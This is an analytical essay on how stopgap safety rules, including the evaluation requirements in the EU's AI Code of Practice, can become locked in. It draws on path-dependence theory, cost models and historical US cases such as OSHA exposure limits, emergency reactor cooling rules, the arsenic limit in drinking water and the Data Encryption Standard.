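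A regulator can solve this problem by setting a date for everyone to switch. Pierson gives the example of Britain's adoption of metric units, which the government could organise because switching was fairly easy and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it at the same time. Developers can make the change easier by running the old and new tests side by side on a few models, so that readers can relate one set of scores to the other. Agreement should also be easier among a dozen companies, whose representatives already meet in a taskforce, than among millions of typists.

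Comparability matters most where a duty depends on it. For example, a company that relies on a safe reference model can't change benchmarks without also running the new ones on that model, so it has to keep the model and its supporting software working. If it can't, it has a strong reason to keep the old benchmark, even if most new models get nearly every question right.

### Public rules have few competitors

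Pierson argues that political institutions lack the pressure of a market, where a better product can win customers without anyone's permission. Rivals rarely displace a public body that performs badly, and people struggle to see how well a policy works or which part is at fault. Politicians face the drawbacks of a reform now, while the benefits often arrive under their successors. Designers also deliberately make institutions hard to change, either to bind their opponents or to make their own promises believable.

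Much of this applies to the Code. If an outdated test misses a dangerous ability, nothing visible may happen until someone misuses the model, and even then investigators may be unable to tell whether a better test would have prevented the harm. But an official who replaces a familiar test has to answer for the disruption immediately. Companies probably signed the Code partly to learn what regulators would expect of them, and frequent changes would make those expectations less predictable.

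The comparison has limits. Pierson's examples of rules that resist change include the EU's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. A revised Code doesn't need a unanimous vote, because each company decides for itself whether to sign. One reluctant company therefore can't stop the others from accepting a better clause, though by refusing to sign it can make them worry about their competitive position.

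### Persistence does not prove a mistake

A practice that lasts for these reasons isn't necessarily a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects and was a good one. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Only the third involves an avoidable error, because people knew of a better, feasible option and didn't adopt it.

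A single benchmark could fit any of the three descriptions. If companies keep it because it still separates dangerous models from harmless ones, its persistence is first-degree. If they chose it in 2025 and someone discovered a flaw in 2027, the original choice was a second-degree case. It becomes third-degree if they keep using the benchmark after that discovery even though a replacement is available whose benefits exceed all the money and effort needed to switch, including the work of getting everyone to agree. Liebowitz and Margolis insist on counting that work, because an improvement that takes more to arrange than it is worth isn't really available.

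They also doubt that third-degree cases are common in markets. Their main example is VHS's victory over Betamax, which a popular story treats as a win for the inferior video format. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years after launching Betamax in 1975. VHS machines that could record for four hours went on sale in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. In this account, buyers wanted longer recordings, and Sony lost despite its early lead. Liebowitz and Margolis had already disputed the evidence about keyboards, including David's report of US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory experiments and found no participants persisting with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

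But the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis describe depend on ownership. The owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. A university group that publishes a better test for sandbagging can't do this, because it has no way to charge for the harm the test prevents. Pierson raises the same objection about institutions in general, arguing that nobody can patent one or raise venture capital against its long-term benefits. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior options in private markets but acknowledged that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

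Harmful lock-in is therefore more plausible for codes than for keyboards, but nobody should assume it. Anyone who claims that a required evaluation is locked in should name the better method, show when companies or officials learned of it, and test both methods on the same models to see what the old one misses. They should then compare the benefit with the full cost of switching. The strongest evidence would be a developer that uses the new method for its own release decisions but sends the AI Office results from the old one. Since that developer has already built the new test and trained people to use it, those costs can't explain why it still reports the old results.

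### Legal safety in the accepted method

A developer may also keep an old method because regulators have accepted it before. The European Commission checks signatories mainly for adherence to the Code, and says they benefit from "increased trust" because they are transparent. The Code allows better methods, but a developer that uses one has to rely on officials to recognise it as better. In its published answers about the Code, the Commission mentions periodic reviews and further guidance, but no procedure for getting a new method accepted in advance.

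Companies that haven't signed the Code face a similar problem when they compare their measures with it. If one of them replaces a question set with a long agent task that measures cyber risk more realistically, it has to explain both the new test and why it left out something that signatories do. The Commission also expects to ask these companies for details of changes to their models over the whole lifecycle. Each departure from the Code therefore brings extra work, even if the company's method is better.

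The AI Office's first formal requests for information, from August 2026, support the same conclusion. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says they show that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

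The wording about the three chapters is Mätzler's, and it goes further than the Act, which requires companies that haven't signed the Code to comply only with the Act's duties. If his wording accurately describes the Office's thinking, these companies can choose their methods but must cover everything the Code covers. All companies would then tend to leave out of their evaluations whatever the Code leaves out, because they would get little credit for work outside it.

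Mätzler also reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An adviser who can judge an unfamiliar test on its merits should make officials less likely to reject a good one. The effect of the channels is harder to predict, because employees could report outdated methods as easily as unusual ones.

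### When a developer will change its method

A simple calculation brings these costs together. A developer that considers only its own interests will adopt a new method if

*G* > *S* + *qR*

Here *G* is the developer's gain from the new method, *S* is the cost of switching, *q* is the probability that the AI Office rejects the method, and *R* is the loss from a rejection. *R* includes repeating the evaluation, delaying the release and losing the hoped-for gain.

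Suppose the new method would save a developer €900,000 over two years. Switching would cost €500,000, which covers building the tests, training staff and running the new tests on older models. The developer estimates a 20% chance that the method will be rejected, and rejection would cost €3 million. With advance acceptance, the developer would pay €100,000 to prepare an application, and the AI Office would confirm before the evaluation that the method satisfies the Code. A 2% chance of rejection would remain, because the developer might apply the method incorrectly or the Office might discover a flaw.

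| | Without advance acceptance | With advance acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | €900,000 | €900,000 |
| Switching cost | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Application | none | €100,000 |
| Expected cost of rejection | 20% of €3 million = €600,000 | 2% of €3 million = €60,000 |
| Total cost | €1,100,000 | €660,000 |
| Decision | Keep the old method | Change |

The new method is equally good in both columns. Without advance acceptance, the developer would switch to it only if it estimated the chance of rejection at below about 13%. With advance acceptance, the developer would switch even if the application cost as much as €340,000. The procedure must also be quick, because an answer that arrives after a model's release is useless for that model.

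Advance acceptance works less well for the methods that matter most to public safety. A test that finds more of a model's dangerous abilities may oblige the developer to add safeguards or postpone a release, so the developer can lose by using it even when the public benefit is large. Suppose the developer expects to lose €300,000 from using such a test, and the other numbers stay the same. Even if the Office accepts the test in advance, switching to it leaves the developer €960,000 worse off.

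The developer will then change only if keeping the old method is risky too. If *p* is the probability that the Office finds the old method to be below the state of the art, and *K* is what that finding would cost, the condition becomes

*G* + *pK* > *S* + *qR*

with the cost of any application added to *S*. If *K* is also €3 million, *p* has to exceed 32% before the developer changes. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations has this effect only if companies believe that the Office will enforce it against methods it used to accept. Advance acceptance removes the penalty for being early, but the Office also has to make it costly to be late.

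### Score the clause

Reviewers rarely know these amounts, but they can rank clauses by asking five questions about the current method or requirement and scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would people have to rebuild or relearn? | Almost nothing | Software or documents | Software and the skills of many people |
| What does a company lose by changing alone? | Nothing | Some comparability or time | A comparison it needs in order to comply |
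| Do auditors or other outsiders sell a service built on it? | No | A few do | Most customers expect that service |
| How would the AI Office treat an alternative? | It has accepted others | Nobody knows | It has accepted only the current one |
| Who has to agree to a change? | The company | The AI Office | The AI Office and the signatories |

Suppose most companies come to use one benchmark, which the Code doesn't mention, to show that new models are as safe as a reference model. To replace it, they would have to rewrite some software (1 point) and lose a comparison they need (2). A few auditors offer the test (1), and the AI Office has so far accepted no other (2). Any company could propose a replacement without a change to the Code's text (0), so the total is 6. The Code's example of 20 business days for evaluators would be easier to change, with a total of 4. A company that gives evaluators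 more time has little to rebuild (0) but releases its model later than competitors (1). Some evaluators sell 20-day contracts (1), and the Office would probably not object to a longer period (0). Changing the text would require the signatories (2).

Reviewers should then separately estimate how likely the clause is to need changing within two years, the longest the Commission intends to wait between reviews. A clause that is hard to change does little harm if it will stay useful, as a duty to record test conditions probably will. Reviewers should look at the benchmark first, because it is hard to replace and new models may soon reach its maximum score. A developer, an outside evaluator and an official should each score the clause before they discuss it, since the developer knows what a new test would cost to build and the official knows what the Office would accept.

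## Check against stopgap rules that became permanent

A score of this kind is a forecast of how companies and officials will behave, and it can be checked against older stopgap rules. Between 1971 and 1975, the United States adopted three sets of safety rules that it expected to improve later: limits on chemicals in workplace air, criteria for cooling a nuclear reactor in an emergency, and limits on contaminants in drinking water. Most of the workplace limits have never changed. Regulators added a better method to the reactor rule after nearly 15 years, but the rule still permits the old one. Regulators took 25 years to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water.

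### Workplace exposure limits

OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, needed enforceable standards from the start. Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 therefore let it, for two years, adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without public hearings or comment. In 1971, OSHA adopted about 425 permissible exposure limits this way, each capping the amount of a substance in the air that workers breathe.

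According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA took about 400 of its exposure limits from rules for government contractors, where they had been copied from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. ACGIH updates its list every year, but OSHA had turned the 1968 edition into law. The limits mostly reflect the immediate effects of exposure and leave out later research on chronic illness at lower doses.

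Congress didn't expect the limits to last. A Senate report called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved". But once the two years were over, OSHA had to make nearly every change under section 6(b), which requires notice, public comment and a hearing if anyone asks for one. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must also show that workers face a significant risk at the current limit before tightening it. By 1988, the agency had issued standards for only 24 substances under section 6(b). At that rate, reviewing all 425 limits once would have taken about 300 years.

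On 19 January 1989, OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule for 428 substances. According to the court ruling in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (Justia), it lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. (A later OSHA notice, from 1993, lists 51 as unchanged and one as raised.) The agency didn't consider another 168 substances in its tables. These figures imply that the tables had held about 430 older limits and that OSHA found nearly half of them too lax. It estimated that the new rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

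Industry groups argued in court that OSHA had lumped too many substances together, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, argued that the limits protected workers too little. They challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but on 7 July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule. The court held that OSHA could cover many substances at once but needed separate evidence for each limit. For most substances, OSHA had cited a few studies and chosen a limit without estimating how much risk workers faced or how much the limit would reduce it.

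The court also rejected the agency's evidence that companies could afford the limits. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, OSHA had compared the cleaners' costs with the sales and profits of the whole personal services sector, which includes funeral homes and beauty shops. The industry said the impact on cleaners would be more than ten times OSHA's estimate.

The judges readily accepted that OSHA could not have analysed 428 substances in detail in the time it had allowed itself, but they held that only Congress could authorise a shortcut, since the one in section 6(a) had long expired. The 1971 limits had never met the court's standard of evidence, but they survived because that standard applied only to their replacements. The AFL-CIO's Seminario told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have let the unchallenged limits stand and sent the others back to OSHA. That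 would have saved about 400 of the new limits. Instead, OSHA returned to enforcing the old ones on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

In 1995, OSHA began a smaller attempt. It listed 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then to seven, studied those seven for several years and regulated none of them. It dropped some because exposures had already fallen or companies had voluntarily brought them down to safe levels, and others because the analysis would have cost too much. At a meeting in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's way of updating them.

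OSHA reports on its website that it has issued complete standards with new limits for 16 agents since 1970. If each of them replaced one of the original 425 limits from 1971, roughly 409, or 96%, remain. ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), a trade-press report, says 95% of current limits have not changed since 1971.

The freeze also affected how inspectors measure exposure. One old dust limit is 20 million particles per cubic foot, but OSHA eventually considered the counting technique no longer viable. In one case it weighed the dust instead, found 4.89 milligrams per cubic metre, and compared this with 3 milligrams, which it had once described as "roughly equivalent" to the old limit. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the conversion for lack of evidence and pointed OSHA to its rulemaking powers. An AI code that sets a threshold on a named benchmark could cause the same problem. Once the benchmark is obsolete,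 nobody can enforce the threshold with a new test unless someone has established how scores on the two tests correspond.

OSHA now tells employers that many of its limits are outdated and inadequate. It publishes them beside the newer limits of California, ACGIH and the government's research institute, and recommends that employers consider using the newer ones. Many large companies also have internal limits. These measures presumably reduce the harm, but OSHA can't fine a company for ignoring a recommendation.

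### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

The American rules on emergency reactor cooling are the closest parallel to a required model evaluation because they fixed the method for predicting a result, while an exposure limit fixes only the result. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency system has to flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, overheats and shatters. Operators can't test this by breaking a pipe in a working plant, so they use an "evaluation model", a set of computer programs and assumptions, to calculate what would happen and compare the answer with the regulator's limits.

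The Atomic Energy Commission published interim criteria on 29 June 1971, and they took effect at once. It had held no hearing, according to another ruling on Justia. The D.C. Circuit's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) quotes all four criteria:

- The calculated temperature of the cladding could not exceed 2,300°F.
- No more than 1% of the cladding could react with water or steam.
- The core had to keep a shape that water could still cool.
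- Cooling had to continue for as long as the fuel's radioactivity required.

The commission said that further experiments might lead it to revise the temperature limit. It also described some acceptable evaluation models but said that "their use is not mandatory", and applicants could propose others. This resembles what drafters now call an equivalence route, a clause that accepts another method if a company shows that it works at least as well.

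Hearings on a permanent rule opened on 27 January 1972. By December, the safety phase alone had filled 122 volumes and more than 22,000 pages, according to vLex's *Nader v. Ray*. The last session was on 25 July 1973, according to an official history reproduced by ICAAD, and the final rule appeared on 4 January 1974. It kept three of the four interim criteria with changes of wording, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F, and added a criterion limiting oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.

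The permanent rule changed the method more than the criteria. The interim version had left the choice of method open, but Appendix K of the permanent rule listed "required and acceptable features" of evaluation models, and operators had to use them. The regulator had just defended its method through 22,000 pages of testimony and probably wanted to see it used. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission, the features included deliberately cautious assumptions to allow for the uncertain data of the time. For example, operators had to assume that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power.

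During the hearings, Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth petitioned for 20 plants to be shut down or run at lower power, partly because some witnesses had criticised the interim criteria. The commission refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision. The court reasoned that if hostile testimony could force a shutdown, a regulator could never consider stricter rules without calling its existing ones into question. Reviews of an interim AI code need similar protection, because companies and officials will avoid them if opening one counts as an admission that the current evaluations don't work.

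Research over the next decade showed that Appendix K greatly overestimated the temperatures in an accident. In 1983 the NRC let operators use statistical analysis to relax the cautious assumptions in their models, except for those that Appendix K required. A rule published in the Federal Register (1988) on 16 September 1988 went further. It let operators use a realistic model if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile adequate for this.

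Suppose a realistic model predicts a peak of 1,700°F, and the operator calculates a 95% chance that the true peak would be below 1,950°F. The plant passes with 250°F to spare. An Appendix K model of the same plant might give 2,150°F, which leaves only 50°F to spare. The operator could use the extra margin to run the reactor at higher power, so many companies had a financial reason to switch to realistic models.

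The NRC didn't make anyone switch. It had asked whether to phase out the old models, and 17 of the 21 commenters who answered wanted to keep them indefinitely. The NRC agreed, since both the old and new methods protected the public adequately. Research had shown that the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula used in some of the old models, can overstate how fast heat leaves the fuel and so understate the fuel's temperature. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable formulas but still allowed it in models it had already approved, because those models were very conservative overall. An operator loses this permission if it changes its model in ways that lower the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

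The same rule contains a useful device for tracking how a method drifts. An operator has to report any significant change or error in its model within 30 days, and a series of small ones becomes significant when

|Δ*T*₁| + |Δ*T*₂| + … + |Δ*T*ₙ| > 50°F

where each Δ*T* is the effect of one change or error on the calculated peak temperature. One error of +40°F and another of −30°F nearly cancel out, but together they count as 70°F and the operator has to report them. The NRC insisted on absolute values because two large mistakes in opposite directions still suggest a poor model. AI developers could report changes to an evaluation setup in the same way, so that a better scaffold can't hide the effect of a smaller computing budget.

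Later changes also made things easier for operators. In October 1999, the NRC proposed to relax the 2% power assumption so that plants could make small, cost-effective power increases. The following March, Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, asked the commissioners to approve the final version. More accurate flow meters had made the assumption unnecessary for some plants. The NRC's advisory committee noted that the change would also avoid many requests for exemptions. A regulator can count such requests, and they are a good sign that a fixed clause is out of date.

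eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the rule, still allowed both methods in July 2026 and kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17%. The rule names two cladding materials, zircaloy and ZIRLO, although three commenters asked in 1988 for wording that covered a range of zirconium alloys. A petition described by FR Tracker sought to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture. The NRC rejected it in July 2025, according to PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025).

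The rule may soon matter less. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of July 2026, would let operators submit their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. Operators could also change some calculation methods without prior review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for 23 November 2026. After decades of small amendments, the strongest push to loosen the method came from outside the agency. The proposal follows a presidential order of May 2025 to revise all the agency's regulations, and the NRC states that it had not previously treated some of the changes as priorities.

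Appendix K errs on the side of caution, so an operator that keeps using it mostly wastes money, and the NRC could let operators do so indefinitely. An outdated AI evaluation is usually not cautious enough, because an old setup tends to understate what newer models can do. The AI Office therefore could not safely let AI developers keep using old evaluations indefinitely.

### Arsenic in drinking water

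The third case shows how a legislature can make an interim rule permanent without anyone deciding that its content is right. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue interim rules quickly and revise them after a scientific study. In December 1975, the EPA set the interim limit for arsenic at 50 micrograms per litre, a number it took from a 1942 Public Health Service standard.

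The revision was slow to arrive, and in 1986 Congress amended the Act to deem existing interim rules national primary drinking water regulations, the Act's permanent category. This sensibly kept the limits in force while the EPA worked on better ones, but it removed the label that marked them as unfinished. Congress also gave the EPA until 1989 to issue new rules for 83 contaminants, including arsenic, but the EPA missed the deadline for arsenic.

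In 1996 Congress tried again, this time with deadlines for arsenic alone. The EPA had to propose a rule by 1 January 2000 and issue the final version a year later. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reported in 1999 that the limit of 50 did not adequately protect public health and should be lowered as soon as possible. The EPA proposed 5 micrograms in 2000 and settled on 10 in January 2001, after weighing the costs for water systems against the benefits. The new administration paused the rule for review, then kept the limit of 10. Water systems had to comply from January 2006, three decades after the interim rule and 64 years after the Public Health Service chose the limit of 50.

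Evidence that arsenic in water causes cancer had been accumulating for years before 1996, so science alone doesn't explain when the limit changed. A deadline for that one contaminant worked within five years, although an earlier deadline for 83 contaminants had failed. Drafters of an interim code could draw a modest lesson from this and attach a review date to each clause they distrust, since a general promise to revisit the whole text is easier to miss. The Act now also restricts the EPA from weakening a limit when it revises one.

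### How typical these cases are

These three cases can't show how often stopgap rules become stuck, because people study them for having lasted. Suppose one country issues 100 interim rules and five outlive their usefulness, while in another country 50 out of 100 do. Someone who studied three of the stuck rules from either country would tell the same story. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need to list all the interim rules from a given period, including those that agencies quickly replaced, and follow each one.

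The nearest thing to such a list is a December 2012 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that between 2003 and 2010, agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal for comment. Of the 123 such major rules that GAO examined closely, agencies asked for comments on 77 after issuing them, but failed to respond to the comments for about a third of those 77. When they did respond, they often changed the rule.

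So agencies often fail to follow up, even on important rules and even when they have invited comments. But GAO's figures measure only whether agencies answered those comments. Many rules issued without a proposal were never meant to be temporary, and a rule that nobody revisits may still be good. A failure rate of one third is a reason to plan for neglect, but it doesn't show that a third of interim rules become obsolete.

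OSHA's troubles are a standard example for what American lawyers call the ossification thesis, the claim that courts and procedural requirements have made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies avoid it. Jason and Susan Yackee tested the thesis in 2012 with rules that the US Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found that the department kept issuing many rules, usually fairly quickly, so they doubted that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied that ossification mainly affects costly and contested rules, which are a small share of the total.

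Both sides may be right. The Yackees' evidence suggests that OSHA's difficulty revising its rules isn't typical of regulators. But a dataset of completed rules leaves out the ones agencies abandoned. After 1995, OSHA spent several years on seven chemicals and dropped the project before proposing anything, so such a dataset would omit it. Evaluation requirements in the Code resemble the contested rules more than the routine ones, because a stricter test can delay a product worth billions.

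Technical standards provide a different comparison. The economist Knut Blind has studied how long formal standards in telecommunications and information technology last, using a large database of publication and withdrawal dates. He used survival analysis, a statistical method that can include standards still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown. Averaging only the withdrawn standards would underestimate how long standards last, because it would leave out those that have lasted longest. Lifetimes differed by country and technology, so a code can't be compared with a single normal lifespan.

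Blind's work shows that standards bodies routinely withdraw and replace standards, so formal status doesn't make a text permanent. But a committee may also replace a standard with a nearly identical one. For the Code, the useful comparison would be how long standards for test methods in fast-moving fields last before their first substantive change.

### What the lasting provisions had in common

Reviewers have no base rate for how often stopgap rules become permanent, but they can still check whether a clause has the features that helped the old rules last. The table compares the three cases with the Code.

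| | Workplace limits | Reactor cooling | Arsenic limit | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the first version | A private list from 1968 | The regulator's existing practice | A health standard from 1942 | Practice at AI companies and institutes, 2024–2025 |
| How it was adopted | Without hearing or comment | Without a hearing | On a short statutory deadline | After about a year and over 1,600 submissions |
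| What a revision requires | Evidence of risk and feasibility for each substance | A formal rulemaking | A formal rulemaking | The AI Office's work and the companies' signatures |
| First major revision | 1989, struck down in 1992 | 1988 | 2001 | None yet |
| Who gained from the revision | Workers, at employers' expense | Operators | Water users, at the suppliers' expense | Depends on the clause |
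| Likely error of an outdated version | Too little protection | Too much caution | Too little protection | Too little protection, for most capability tests |

All three first versions drew on existing material, and none had an expiry date. OSHA's limits lasted mainly because adopting them had taken almost no evidence, while replacing them took a great deal. The Code's drafters consulted far more widely than OSHA did in 1971, and the AI Office doesn't have to prove a significant risk before it proposes a change. But the companies that a stricter clause would burden have to sign it.

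The reactor case suggests that revisions pass more easily when they save the regulated companies money. In 1988, 19 commenters from the nuclear industry supported the change. The workplace and arsenic revisions both imposed costs. The workplace revision failed in court, and the arsenic revision needed an act of Congress with a specific deadline. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but economic self-interest would produce the same pattern. Reviewers should therefore expect companies to propose updates to clauses that have become too strict, but should look for overly weak clauses themselves.

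Some of the oldest provisions have lasted because they are sound. The requirements that a damaged core stay coolable and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needs it have survived since 1971 with only small changes of wording. They set goals for the cooling system without prescribing how to calculate whether it meets them. Anyone drafting the rule from scratch today would probably include both. The trouble came from the calculation features in Appendix K and the list of cladding materials, which depended on what engineers knew and used at the time.

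Besides scoring a clause on the five questions, reviewers should consider which way it would err if it stayed the same for ten years while models kept improving. A requirement to keep detailed test records would cost companies some money, but a fixed limit on the computing time a model may use in a test would make dangerous models look safer every year. Reviewers should deal with the limit first, even if its score is lower.

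## Check against provisional rules that were revised

Three other American rules also began with thin evidence, but the bodies in charge revised them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, relaxed its rules on genetic engineering after 30 months. The government took 22 years to stop recommending an encryption standard whose key was too short. It took 13 years to reverse its advice on passwords, and many organisations still follow the old advice.

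### Recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, because nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a source such as a tumour virus could infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to its estimated risk. They knew their estimates were partly guesses, so they proposed to start with strict precautions and adjust them as knowledge improved.

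NIH's director turned these recommendations into guidelines on 23 June 1976, after public meetings. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* governed the research that NIH supported and combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility like those that house the deadliest viruses. Biological containment ran from EK1, which used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, to EK2 and EK3, which used weakened strains. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A team that used a weaker bacterium could work in a less secure room. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, it needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

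The case for relaxing these rules rested mainly on evidence about K-12. In British tests published in 1975, volunteers swallowed the strain and it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman told NIH they unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Participants at a meeting in Ascot, England, the following January concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in K-12 was no more dangerous than handling the virus. NIH then lowered many of the containment levels in a revision that took effect on 2 January 1979.

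Some Falmouth participants complained that the chairman's summary left out the open question of whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to hardier gut bacteria. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the focus on epidemics drew attention away from laboratory workers, who could fall ill without infecting anyone else. Both objections have merit, because the specialists had good evidence on one hazard and NIH relied on it when relaxing rules meant to cover several.

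The revised guidelines also made further changes easier. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the standing Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in open session, and NIH's director then decided. A proposal could cover a single category of experiment without changing the rest of the text. The director had to find that it posed no significant risk to health or the environment, so the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted less protection. OSHA, by contrast, bears the burden of proof when it tightens a workplace limit. The committee also gained 14 new members in December 1978, six from outside biology.

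In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and this time it could cite a direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH had inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and given the bacteria to mice, and the mice were not infected. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the results were less reassuring than they looked, because some forms of the cloned DNA had infected mice when injected and one virus could not represent every hazard.

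Not all the changes went as far as biologists wanted. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH simplified them and kept them binding on the institutions it funded. NIH kept amending the guidelines for decades. In 2019 it changed the committee's role and removed gene-transfer trial reporting duties that duplicated other regulators' requirements.

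Most of the researchers under NIH's rules wanted the revisions, an advantage few safety regulators have. The changes saved them money and time, as happened with reactor operators in 1988. NIH was also free to revise the rules itself. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research by law, and if one had passed, the 1979 revision might have needed a much slower federal rulemaking. Nobody has traced an outbreak to these experiments since, which suggests that NIH was right to relax the rules, though it couldn't have been sure in 1979.

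### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles data with a 56-bit secret key, so an attacker who tries every key has to search 2^56, or about 72 million billion, possibilities. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued DES for federal agencies in January 1977. The bureau had first published IBM's design for comment and held two public workshops, according to NIST's official history, *Data Encryption Standard*.

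Critics thought the key too short from the start. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find any key in about a day. Such a machine would also become cheaper at a fairly predictable rate. If it costs *C* today and the price of computing halves every *h* years, an attacker with a budget of *B* can afford it after *t* years, where

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C* / *B*)

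With *C* at $20 million, *B* at $250,000 and prices halving every two years, *t* is about 12.6 years, so an attacker could have afforded the machine by about 1990.

The standard required a review within five years. The first review, in 1983, caused no difficulty, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. In 1987 the National Security Agency wanted to stop endorsing DES, but banks had built their systems around it and had no adequate substitute, so the government reaffirmed it. NIST's *Proposed Reaffirmation of FIPS 46-1 DES* (1992), the notice for the third review, invited comments on the costs and benefits of several alternatives. During that review, the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average.

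NIST reaffirmed DES in December 1993 anyway, believing that the key was long enough for the standard's expected life. The one significant change let agencies run DES in software as well as hardware. But NIST also announced in *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* that it would consider more secure alternatives at the next review, in 1998.

NIST began looking for a successor to DES in January 1997, before anyone had publicly broken the cipher. That June, volunteers found a key after pooling thousands of computers for several months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 1999 the group and a network of volunteers took 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*.

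The Secretary of Commerce approved a new version that October. In NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999), the agency explained that after a recent attack with purpose-built hardware it could no longer support ordinary DES for many applications. Agencies could keep it only in existing systems. For everything else, NIST preferred Triple DES, which the private sector had developed with NIST's help and which banks already used. Triple DES encrypts a message *P* with one key, decrypts the result with a second and encrypts it again with a third:

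*E*(*K*₃, *D*(*K*₂, *E*(*K*₁, *P*)))

If all three Triple DES keys are the same, the decryption step cancels the first encryption and leaves ordinary DES. An agency could therefore buy Triple DES equipment, run it as ordinary DES until the organisations it communicated with had upgraded, and then switch to different keys. NIST recommended this for new purchases wherever it was feasible. Triple DES was slower, though, because it needs three times as much computing. Its 168-bit key was also only about as strong as a 112-bit key against some attacks, according to GCN's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001).

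The permanent replacement came from an open competition in which cryptographers submitted 15 designs and spent two years publicly attacking one another's work. NIST chose the Belgian design Rijndael in October 2000 and issued it as the Advanced Encryption Standard in November 2001. NIST withdrew DES on 19 May 2005, according to the catalogue entry for its *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999). Triple DES, which NIST had introduced as a stopgap until 2001, remained acceptable for encrypting new data until the end of 2023.

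The review clause had less effect than its reputation suggests, since the government completed three reviews without changing the algorithm. The clause did make NIST examine the key on known dates, and in 1993 it gave NIST an occasion to warn users that a change might be coming. Edward Roback, who led NIST's computer security division, gave the reviews more credit, telling GCN that a routine check in 1996 had made it clear that DES would not last. NIST's notices list no review that year, so the check may have been informal.

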